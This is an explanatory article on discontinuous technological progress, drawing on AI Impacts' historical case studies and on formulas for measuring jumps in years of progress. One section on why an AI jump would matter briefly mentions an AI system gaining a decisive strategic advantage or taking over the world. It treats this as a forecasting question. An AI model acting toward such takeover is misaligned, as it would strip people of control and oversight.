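# Discontinuous technological progress and how people respond to it

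## What does it mean for technology to jump ahead of its trend?

Over about a thousand years, people raised the power of their explosives from roughly half that of the same weight of TNT to roughly twice that. Then in 1945 the atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT. These figures come from Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), which summarises what Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, found when they searched history for such leaps.

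Most technologies improve fairly steadily, so their past progress is a usable guide to their future progress. Discontinuous technological progress is the exception, when one advance brings as much improvement as the old trend would have brought in decades or centuries. Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence took up the subject because they disagreed about whether AI would be such an exception. The subject also raises the questions of whether people see a break in a trend coming and what they do once it has arrived.

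### Metrics, trends and jumps

A metric is a measurable quantity whose record value we can track over time, such as the longest bridge span or the energy that a kilogram of explosive releases. A single invention can affect many metrics, and they need not change together. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists metrics including the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of workers injured.

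Whether nuclear weapons were a leap depends on the metric. They were an enormous one in explosive power per kilogram, but perhaps not one at all in power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost a little over $10,000 a ton around 1920. Building an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, even leaving out the Manhattan Project's factories. The comparison is rough, and somewhat unfair to the bomb because the TNT price covers only the explosive material, but it shows no clear gain in power per dollar.

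A trend is the pattern in past records, which forecasters extend to estimate the next record. Most trends are linear or exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so a metric that starts at *x* and gains *a* units per year is *x* + *at* after *t* years. Exponential growth multiplies the metric by the same factor *g* every year, which gives *x* × *g*^*t*. At 7% growth per year (*g* = 1.07), a quantity doubles in about ten years.

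A jump's measured size can depend heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) treated progress in explosives as exponential and counted fewer than two doublings in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, then more than eleven at once. That jump equals about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and assuming a straight line would have given a far more extreme figure. AI Impacts later revised the 6,000-year estimate to about 7,000 years.

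A discontinuity, or jump, is an advance that puts a metric at least ten years ahead of its past trend. Its size in years is the time the old trend would have needed to make the same progress, minus the time that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A jump is robust if a researcher judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. This judgment is needed because, when the old data are sparse or erratic, a new point can land decades ahead of the best-guess trend without being very surprising.

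A discontinuity in technological progress is an advance that is unusually large compared with the pace of progress before it. This differs from the mathematical meaning, under which every new record would count as a discontinuity, because records always advance in steps.

### Four things that people confuse

People who talk about "sudden" or "rapid" progress may mean any of four things. The table shows yearly values of an imaginary metric for each.

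| | Pace before year 0 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | +2 a year | 100 | 102 | 104 | 166 | 168 | 170 |
| Lasting change of growth rate | +2 a year | 100 | 102 | 104 | 114 | 124 | 134 |
| Fast but smooth progress | doubles every year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Short time until an event (at 110) | +2 a year | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |

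With the single jump, the metric goes from 104 to 166 in one year. The old trend would not have reached 166 until year 33, so the advance comes 30 years early and counts as a moderate discontinuity. Progress then returns to its old pace, and the metric keeps its 30-year lead.

A lasting increase in the growth rate produces a smaller lead at first than a single jump does. If the metric begins to gain ten units a year instead of two, after one year it is only four years ahead of the old trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the lead grows by four years every year, and by year 10 it is larger than the lead from the single jump.

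Whether data show a jump or a change in growth rate can depend partly on how researchers draw the trend. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164. When AI Impacts measured the records against linear progress over the whole history, it found no jump of more than ten years of progress. When it divided the history into several straight lines, it found four jumps, of 12 to 25 years.

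Fast but smooth progress doesn't surprise anyone who knows the trend. In the table, the metric grows 32-fold in five years, and a forecaster would have predicted each reading exactly. Transatlantic cables are a real example of progress that stayed smooth through a change of technology. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in their total capacity between 1956 and 2018, although optical fibre replaced copper in that period. Smooth progress can also be slow. In Daniel Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace said that chess programs started at roughly amateur level and took about fifty years to surpass the best humans.

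Whether a technology jumps ahead of its trend does not by itself determine how soon an event will happen. Suppose that a battery becomes light enough for aircraft when the metric reaches 110. In the table, that is five years away on the existing trend, without any jump. Similarly, someone who expects human-level AI soon need not expect a jump, and someone who expects it late may think it will come with one.

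Compression occurs when progress that would have taken decades on the past trend arrives within a few years, in one step or many. The single jump in the table is an example, since it brings three decades of progress in a year. Compression can also happen without a jump. If a metric that used to gain two units a year begins to gain twenty, each yearly reading adds ten years of progress at the old rate. This moves the metric nine years further ahead of the old trend, just short of a discontinuity. Five years at the new rate bring half a century of progress. It may make little difference to a government or profession that has to adjust whether that progress came in one step or five.

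### How the AI Impacts project began

Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, started AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment. By its own account, the group grew out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes through structured arguments. Its founders turned to the risks of AI when they realised how little research existed on a subject that affected so many decisions, including their own. They based the group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Grace told Filan that their method is to break large questions into smaller ones until they reach something a researcher can look up. For example, asking whether AI will suddenly jump ahead can lead to asking whether good cotton gins already existed just before Eli Whitney built his famous one in 1793.

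The search for jumps came out of a dispute about AI. In January 2015 Grace noted that some observers thought a massive jump in AI likely, partly because new software can spread quickly and AI might improve itself. History offered few precedents. She thought the question worth settling early because the answer determines which other evidence is worth collecting. A forecaster can measure how fast AI is advancing and how far it has to go, or track the rate at which machines replace workers, but these measurements are much less useful if AI advances by a leap than if it advances gradually. Argument alone had not resolved the dispute, and Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, still found the debate disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind.

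In August 2015, the group also began offering the public money for cases of abrupt progress (Grace, 2015, *Introducing research bounties*). AI Impacts (2015) asked entrants to email a paragraph of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", with sources that preferably included a series of past values. A good example would earn between $50 and $500. Bigger and more sudden leaps were worth more, and the ideal was more than twenty times a normal year's progress in under a year. Examples were also worth more if the metric covered a whole class of things, such as a type of software rather than one version of one program.

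The group offered its top price for another case that was as strong an example as nuclear weapons. At that point it had only one other strong example, the high-temperature superconductors of the 1980s, which carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported the offer in *Discover* magazine and noted that Elon Musk had provided some of the group's funding. The bounty closed in November 2016.

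The call for jumps, together with questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and the researchers' own searches, produced around ninety suggestions. About fifty of these were still unexamined or unfinished at the end of 2019, many because of a lack of data. Because people were asked specifically for jumps, the collection is better for showing what jumps look like than how often they occur.

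The investigation had covered 38 trends by 2020. Many people contributed over the years, and its main authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. Nuño Sempere independently examined ship sizes and the time it takes to travel round the world.

### Why a jump in AI would matter

Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. AI Impacts argues that if advanced AI comes with a large jump, it is more likely to arrive sooner than people predicted, to shift power on a large scale and to be dangerous. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* names two outcomes that arguably require a jump: a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so great that its holder can impose its will on everyone else, and a single high-stakes deployment of a new system.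 This is because under gradual progress, rivals tend to hold systems almost as good as the leader's, and everyone has had some practice with slightly weaker ones. After a jump, neither may be true. A jump would also leave little time to prepare, so people would have to do the useful work beforehand, without a reliable trend to show when it had to be finished.

It is less clear how far these dangers depend on a jump in the strict sense. Grace thinks a small group or an AI system could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considers this less likely. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. According to AI Impacts, it would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. If the loop ran quickly enough, though, outside observers might not notice the difference.

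Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) takes its wording from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 of effects "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The term describes AI's effects on the world, whereas AGI describes what a system can do, and the two could arrive years apart. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

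Both ends of that period are hard to pin down. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* therefore measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all of their intellectual work. On the "fast" view, AI would first improve itself for some months and then deliver centuries' worth of new technology within months or even days. On the "slow" view, the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly. On this account, people who agree that AGI is close can still disagree almost completely about what follows. Power could also shift without a jump in AI itself, if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons.

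"Slow" is an awkward word for such fast change. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

The question that started the project remains open. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended his view of AI as a "normal technology" but said it holds unless some future discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. Such self-improvement could compress progress on a very large scale, but by AI Impacts' definition it would be a discontinuity only if one of its steps put some metric ten years ahead of its trend.

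## How is a jump measured in years of progress?

A researcher works out how many years early an advance came by estimating when it would have come if the old trend had continued. AI Impacts does this with fairly simple algebra. The harder part is deciding what to measure and which past records to compare it with, and for the atomic bomb one such decision changes the answer more than 500-fold.

### Building the trend

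The researchers first chose metrics, favouring those that seemed likely to contain a jump and that they could find data for. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. For bridges they chose the longest span, the distance between two neighbouring supports. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* explains that span is a better sign of technological progress than total length, because a builder with more money can add spans more easily than lengthen each one. Measuring span still requires deciding what counts as a bridge, since one cable car has a span of 2,831 metres, over 800 metres longer than any bridge in the data.

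Next they collect record values, the best figures anyone is known to have reached by each date. When the sources are vague, AI Impacts uses the figure it is confident of, so it records "10 to 12" as 10. If an improvement happened at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015, the researchers date it to 2015.

Gaps in the records matter most just before an apparent jump, because they make steady progress look sudden. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* measures the supersonic airliner Concorde as a 19-year jump in 1973, but it found no records for crossing the Atlantic in the fifteen years before. It therefore tests whether a missing record could explain the jump. The fastest crossing below the speed of sound came in 1979, in an aircraft from 1965. Even if somebody had flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been around twenty years ahead of the trend.

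Records that look too good to be true also make jumps harder to measure. For the age of sail, the researchers used a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages and found only three that set speed records, all so much faster than the other voyages that they might be errors. The researchers did not count these three as possible jumps, but did use them to estimate the long-run trend. Replacing them with slower, more credible voyages did not seem to affect which later jumps the researchers found.

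The researchers then decide how far back the relevant trend goes and what shape it has. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might judge an advance in 1992 against a straight line starting in 1967. They assume a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They tend to treat a curve that does not bend upwards as linear, and to lean towards exponential when the data are ambiguous. They reconsider these judgments at each new record.

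Finally, they calculate the past rate from only the first and last records in the chosen stretch, rather than fitting a line through all the points. The records in between can influence which stretch and shape they choose, but not the rate once that choice is made.

### The two formulas

Suppose the chosen stretch begins with the value *x*₀ in year *t*₀ and ends with *x*₁ in year *t*₁, the last record before the advance. The advance then sets a new record, *x*₂, in year *t*₂. On a linear trend, the past yearly gain *a* and the size of the jump are:

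*a* = (*x*₁ − *x*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

jump = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / *a* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

On an exponential trend, what matters is how many times larger the metric has become, so the logarithm of the ratio replaces the difference:

*r* = ln(*x*₁ / *x*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

jump = ln(*x*₂ / *x*₁) / *r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, because each doubling adds the same amount to it. The rest of the calculation works as before.

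AI Impacts illustrates the method with a hypothetical metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year and has now reached 800. The 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the metric had instead been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at 600, the exponential formula would give about 81 years. The two results are close because 800 is only a third more than 600. They differ much more when the new record is many times the old one.

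Subtracting the elapsed years prevents delayed progress from counting as a jump. If a metric doesn't improve for 100 years and then improves by 100 years' worth of progress at once, the result is zero.

### The George Washington Bridge

The George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet. The previous record, from 1929, was 1,850 feet. The project starts the trend in 1826, when the record was 577 feet. On a linear trend:

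*a* = (1,850 − 577) / (1929 − 1826) = 12.36 feet a year

jump = (3,501 − 1,850) / 12.36 − 2 ≈ 132 years

On an exponential trend:

*r* = ln(1,850 / 577) / 103 = 0.0113, or about 1.1% a year

jump = ln(3,501 / 1,850) / 0.0113 − 2 ≈ 54 years

The bridge is therefore a large discontinuity under one trend shape and a moderate one under the other. AI Impacts used the linear figure, and the earlier records give some support for that. Exponential growth would have sped up, but the record rose by about 18 feet a year from 1826 until the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, and by less than 6 feet a year from then until 1929.

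The size of the jump also depends on the trend's starting date. A linear trend starting in 1883 would put the George Washington Bridge about 295 years ahead, and one starting with the Roman bridges of the first century BC would put it more than 1,800 years ahead. The project's choice of 1826 gives a comparatively small jump.

One jump can also make the next one smaller when measured in years. The Golden Gate Bridge added another 699 feet in 1937 but was only 19 years ahead of the trend, because the George Washington Bridge had raised the average rate of progress. At the rate before 1931, the Golden Gate Bridge would have been about 51 years ahead.

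### The atomic bomb

For explosives, the metric is power relative to the same weight of TNT. The trend starts with gunpowder, at 0.5 in the year 800, and ends with hexanitrobenzene, at 1.85 in 1942. "Fat Man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500. On an exponential trend:

*r* = ln(1.85 / 0.5) / (1942 − 800) = 0.001146, or just over 0.1% a year

jump = ln(4,500 / 1.85) / 0.001146 − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

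On a linear trend:

*a* = (1.85 − 0.5) / 1,142 = 0.00118 a year

jump = (4,500 − 1.85) / 0.00118 − 3 ≈ 3.8 million years

The bomb is far beyond the 100-year threshold by either number, and AI Impacts found that it is still more than 3,000 years ahead on an exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder. But neither number is a believable forecast of when chemists would have matched the bomb, because nobody can know that a trend would have held for thousands of years, let alone millions.

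Errors in the data would also have little effect on the result. At the old exponential rate, explosive power took about 600 years to double, so even if the estimate of the bomb's power were off by a factor of two, the jump would change by only about 600 years. AI Impacts left out many explosives invented between 800 and 1942, but these would not change the rate, which depends only on the first and last records. They would matter only if they showed a different kind of trend, which the researchers thought unlikely because early explosives all had similar power. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's power, because its weight includes the casing and machinery while the other figures cover only the explosive.

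### Thin data and changing trends

An advance needs at least two earlier records before it can count as a jump, because one record is not enough to establish a trend. The researchers also exclude an advance if they think earlier data is missing or if its value is too uncertain.

Researchers can sometimes reason around a gap in the data. Those studying ship size had no long series for the world's largest ships, but they had one for the Royal Navy's largest. The world record could never be lower than the Navy's, and three years before the steamship *Great Eastern* appeared in 1858, it was only about 4% higher. The world record therefore cannot have been rising much faster than the Navy's, and the *Great Eastern* was far above that trend.

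Jumps are harder to measure when progress speeds up and stays fast. After one jump, AI Impacts does not assume the faster pace will last, and generally still judges the next advance against the old trend. After two jumps in a row, it starts a new trend at the third point.

The size of a jump in years depends on which earlier trend it is measured against. When the Focke-Wulf Condor crossed the Atlantic at 174 knots in 1938, two earlier aircraft had held the speed record. AI Impacts measured the Condor against the trend set by those aircraft, which made it a 19-year jump. At the steamships' rate of progress, it would have been about 160 years ahead.

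The third-point rule also makes the result depend on how often somebody recorded the metric. Suppose the metric in the invented example had climbed from 400 to 600 over a century, then risen to 800 in five yearly steps of 40. If somebody recorded it every year, the first step is a 19-year jump and the second is a jump of about 16 years. From the third step on, 40 units a year is the new trend and there are no more jumps. If nobody recorded the metric between 600 and 800, the same history contains a single jump of 95 years. When records are sparse, a lasting change in growth rate can look like a single large jump.

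### Who decides that a jump is robust?

The formulas can produce a large number from an unremarkable event. In 1884 the Washington Monument became the tallest structure ever built, at 169 metres, just nine metres taller than Lincoln Cathedral, which had taken the record in 1311. The project's trend starts with a five-metre structure in 10,000 BC, and from then until 1311 the record rose by an average of only 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate, nine metres of growth would take about 679 years. Only 573 years had passed since 1311, so the monument counts as a 106-year jump.

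Grace, who judged robustness for the project, did not count the monument as robust. Of the 88 discontinuities found with the formulas, she counted only 20 as robust.

For bridges, AI Impacts also uses "robust" in a weaker sense, meaning that a discontinuity remained under each of the few linear trends the researchers tried. Five of their eight bridge discontinuities met this test, including Tibet's Chakzam Bridge, from 1430, which came out 2,230 years ahead of the trend. Grace accepted only the George Washington Bridge as a clear break. The Tibetan bridge had too few earlier records, some over a thousand years old, for anyone to be sure what the trend was or what other bridges existed.

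A different researcher might draw the line elsewhere. Grace expected more checking to correct many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten events with large, robust discontinuities gained or lost more than three entries. This is her estimate of the project's reliability, and the evidence would be stronger if several people had judged the same graphs independently.

### Describing the past and predicting it

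*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) distinguishes two aims of the research: describing how a metric changed over time, and finding out how well someone could have predicted the change at the time. Both aims lead to the same calculation when there was a clear trend before the jump, but Korzekwa gives three situations in which they don't. A jump of 132 years may therefore not measure how wrong a forecaster would have been.

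In the first, later data show the shape of the trend. When aircraft first crossed the Atlantic, it was unclear whether steamship speeds had been growing linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear. On that trend, Korzekwa says, steamships would have needed 500 years to match the speed of the first non-stop flight. The project's published calculation, which uses speeds from 1841 and 1909, gives a jump of 351 years. An exponential curve through the same two speeds gives about 101 years, so a forecaster who had expected exponential progress would have been much less wrong.

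In the second, researchers today have information that nobody had then. Builders and armies in different parts of the world set records without knowing about each other, and governments kept some of their work secret. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that when the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, no one knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes.

In the third situation, people know something more useful than the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, worked extremely badly. The second, in 1866, performed about as well as other good cables of its day, and AI Impacts measured it as a jump of 1,335 years. But a sensible engineer in 1860 would have asked how long it would take to get a normal cable working and when somebody would pay for another expedition, rather than extrapolating from the speeds of ships and one faulty cable.

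Korzekwa accepts that simulated predictions might be more valuable to forecasters and would correct misleading results like this one. The project still focused on description, partly because simulating a prediction means inventing a forecaster and guessing what they would have thought. Descriptions are also easier to reuse and to compare across technologies. As a result, a jump's size in years does not measure how surprised well-informed people were, or should have been.

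### Which results depend on the method?

The table applies both formulas to the records behind each of the ten events on Grace's list. Figures are approximate.

| Event and metric | Years ahead of a linear trend | Years ahead of an exponential trend | Shape the project used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height) | 35,800 | 8,500 | Exponential |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 (ship tonnage) | 1,790 | 416 | Exponential |
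| First transatlantic cable, 1858 (message speed) | 2,085 | 203 | Linear |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 (message speed) | 1,335 | 12 | Linear |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude) | 227 | 60 | Linear |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 (travel speed) | 351 | 101 | Linear |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 (span) | 132 | 54 | Linear |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 (power by weight) | 3.8 million | 6,800 | Exponential |
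| Intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed of weapon delivery) | 524 | 28 | Linear |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 (temperature) | 140 | 33 | Linear |

All ten events are at least ten years ahead on both linear and exponential trends, so they count as discontinuities on either one. Whether they count as large discontinuities, more than a century ahead, often depends on which trend is chosen. Five of the ten fall below 100 years on an exponential trend, and the first Atlantic flight is only just above. The exponential figures are not necessarily right, and for steamships Korzekwa's later data favour the linear trend. Grace allows for three changes to the list, but this does not obviously cover a different choice of trend.

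Other curves can change the result even more. The *Great Eastern*'s lead drops to 11 or 13 years if ship sizes were following a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The bomb and the pyramid have the most room for error, because both are thousands of years ahead on either shape.

The ranking of the jumps also depends on whether they are measured against linear or exponential trends. On linear trends, the second telegraph cable was almost six times as large a jump as the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War. The gun's jump was five times as large as the cable's on exponential trends.

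## Which technologies jumped a century ahead, and why?

Ten events clearly put a metric more than a century ahead of its trend, and four of them were new ways to get something across the Atlantic. The other six were a pyramid, a ship, a gun, a bridge, a bomb and a superconducting ceramic. The table gives the record before and after each event, and the size of the jump relative to the trend curve that AI Impacts chose. A knot is 1.85 kilometres an hour.

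| Event | Year | Metric | Previous record | New record | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship tonnage | 3,853 (Royal Navy) | 22,990 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 455 knots | 35,400 knots | 1,335 |
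| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 17 km | 42.3 km | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1,850 ft | 3,501 ft | 132 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Power relative to the same weight of TNT | 1.85 | 4,500 | 6,800 |
| R-7 intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 288 knots | about 10,000 knots | 524 |
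| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 35 K | 93 K | 140 |

The researchers suggested causes for these jumps after identifying them, often after a brief investigation. They did not test the explanations systematically, and several jumps have more than one plausible cause.

### Crossing the Atlantic

Only a vehicle that can cross the ocean can set a transatlantic speed record. A new kind of vehicle can therefore get faster for years without affecting the record, then break it by a wide margin as soon as it has enough range.

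Aircraft jumped a century ahead of steamships in transatlantic speed in 1919. Steamships took more than ten days to cross in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s, according to Transport Geography's *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Their record speed rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, a gain of about 0.22 knots a year. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 26 knots in 1903, but the first aeroplanes covered only hundreds of feet and the ocean was at least 1,600 miles wide. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' machine had been able to cross at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a jump.

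In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. Aircraft had therefore gained about 80 knots in 16 years, or 5 knots a year. Each year's gain equaled almost 23 years of steamship progress, so after subtracting the year that passed, aircraft moved about 22 years further ahead of the steamship trend every year. Over 16 years, these gains plus the original six-year lead add up to the jump of roughly 350 years.

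Aircraft speed did not jump in 1919. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year one in 1956. This is good evidence that the jump in Atlantic crossing speed came from range. The First World War may also have made the jump larger, because the *Daily Mail* newspaper suspended its large prize for the first crossing during the war while aircraft kept getting faster.

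The first intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because a missile's speed determines its range. A ballistic missile has power only at the start of its flight and then coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with horizontal speed *u* travels:

range = 2*u*² / *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, the missile needs a horizontal speed of about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. The record before the missile was 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation airliner in 1945, and the record had been rising by about 18 knots a year. So even the slowest missile that could cross the ocean would have been about 350 years ahead of the trend.

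Nobody is sure how fast the first missiles flew, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* uses the same physics to check the result. The jump would be under 100 years only if the missile flew slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Somebody watching rockets could have predicted this jump. A rocket that could fly 300 kilometres was already eight times as fast as the Constellation, but it could not set a transatlantic record because its range was too short. Range grows with the square of speed, so the rocket needed to become only about three times as fast to cross the Atlantic. A forecaster could have estimated the date of the jump by extending the trend in rocket speed to about 6,900 knots, the speed needed for the crossing. The formula relating range to speed would have given the jump's minimum size.

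The forecast depends on rockets improving faster than aircraft. Grace points out that if both had improved at the same pace, aircraft might have reached similar speeds before a rocket could cross the ocean, and there would have been no jump. In fact, the Soviet R-7 flew successfully in August 1957, and the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

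The telegraph also had to cross the ocean before it could affect the record. People were already sending telegrams over land, but until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that choosing an ocean route excludes technologies that work only over land or short distances, such as semaphore towers. The researchers expected this to make a jump more likely. They also looked at a broader measure of communications, multiplying how much information a system can carry by how far it can carry it. This measure rose without a jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both cables.

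The first cable was fast only for short messages. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President James Buchanan took 16 hours to send. At that rate, Grace estimates, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) explains that the signals were weak and operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer tried raising the voltage, which destroyed the cable's insulation after about 400 messages.

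The 1866 cable carried a short message almost 80 times as fast as the first one. Replacing the first cable took eight years, largely because supporters were hard to find. In 1865 the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when it broke and they lost the end at sea. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts, raised money for them and put in much of his own. Grace thinks he may have brought forward fast communication across the Atlantic by years, but made little difference to the size of either jump, because any working cable would have been far faster than a ship.

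### New physics

Every earlier explosive released energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules, but the atomic bomb released it from atomic nuclei, where the forces are much stronger. AI Impacts thinks this difference explains the jump better than the chain reaction does. Replacing chemical fuel with nuclear fuel should produce a similar jump in how much energy people can store in a given weight, though not necessarily in how cheaply they can store it.

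A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, so engineers could not begin with a tiny weapon and improve it gradually. The United States also spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

High costs can produce a jump if a government has to save for a long time and then spend everything at once. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* finds that this explanation does not fit the history, because the Americans tried to build a bomb almost as soon as they realised it was feasible. The bomb seems to have been worth its cost before anybody knew it was possible. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally doubted that they were possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* An earlier discovery might have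 changed the date of the jump, but the gap between chemical and nuclear energy would still have existed.

The same article suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most. If many people are looking for improvements, they will probably find small ones before somebody finds a very large one. The bomb fits this idea, since its leap was in explosive power per unit of weight and not clearly in power per dollar. The Atlantic crossing also weakly supports it. Steamship companies competed for an unofficial speed title, the Blue Riband, and their record rose in small steps. Aircraft later broke the record in larger steps, when fewer people seem to have been trying to beat it.

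The superconductor also surprised physicists because the leading theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, appeared to set a temperature limit of around 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. The first known superconductor, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 K. By 1973 the record had risen to about 23 K, and physicists thought it could not go much further.

In 1986 researchers found a ceramic, LaBaCuO₄, that superconducted at 35 K. The kind of material was unexpected, but the temperature was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace did not consider it a clear break. The next year a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 K. This was an increase of 58 K, whereas the record had previously risen by about 0.41 K a year.

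AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes a jump followed by faster progress, averaging 5.7 K a year. But at ordinary pressure, the record reached 133 K in 1993 and then stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Sabine's Newsletter reports that researchers in Texas have now raised it to 151 K. The record has therefore risen by an average of no more than 0.6 K a year since 1993, close to the rate before ceramic superconductors.

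New physics does not always bring a jump. Grace counted about 70 scientific advances of similar importance in the twentieth century, and few of them seem to have led directly to new capabilities. Particle accelerators depend heavily on physics, but the energy of their particles never jumped ahead by more than ten years. In the two cases, researchers had new physics, but they also found a far better option that earlier experts had thought impossible or had not known to look for.

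### Unusual effort and demand

A metric can also jump when somebody wants an extreme result much more than anyone did before. During the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun to bombard Paris from about 75 miles away, and its shells rose to 42.3 kilometres. The previous altitude record, about 17 kilometres, belonged to "Max", a German naval gun from 1914.

The Paris Gun was a poor weapon by most other standards. It fired a small payload, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was accurate enough only to hit a city. The Germans mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had thought it worth giving up so much accuracy and destructive power for range. If so, the jump in altitude came more from a change in what people wanted than from a sudden advance in gun-making.

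The Germans never handed over a complete gun to the Allies, so its exact abilities are uncertain. But people in Paris saw the shells land and knew roughly where the gun was, and a shell's range is closely related to its height. A more serious worry is that the researchers may have missed other guns. These could spread the jump out but would probably not remove it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) argues that even steady progress between 1914 and 1918 would have meant more than 50 years of unexpected progress in each of those years.

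The George Washington Bridge combined strong demand with a new design. New York's suburbs were growing, more people were buying cars and the public wanted better roads and bridges. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes how the Port of New York Authority, founded in 1921, set up a division to design bridges. Othmar Ammann's 1924 design put the towers close to either shore of the Hudson River, so the river's width required a span of about 3,500 feet, regardless of how long earlier bridges had been.

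The bridge depended on new engineering as well as demand. Ammann used a new theory of bridge design and made the deck much thinner for its length than usual, without the stiffening trusses that engineers normally added. Grace is not sure why the span was so exceptional, but notes that the bridge was the world's busiest for motor vehicles as of 2016, so the site was an unusually valuable place to build one.

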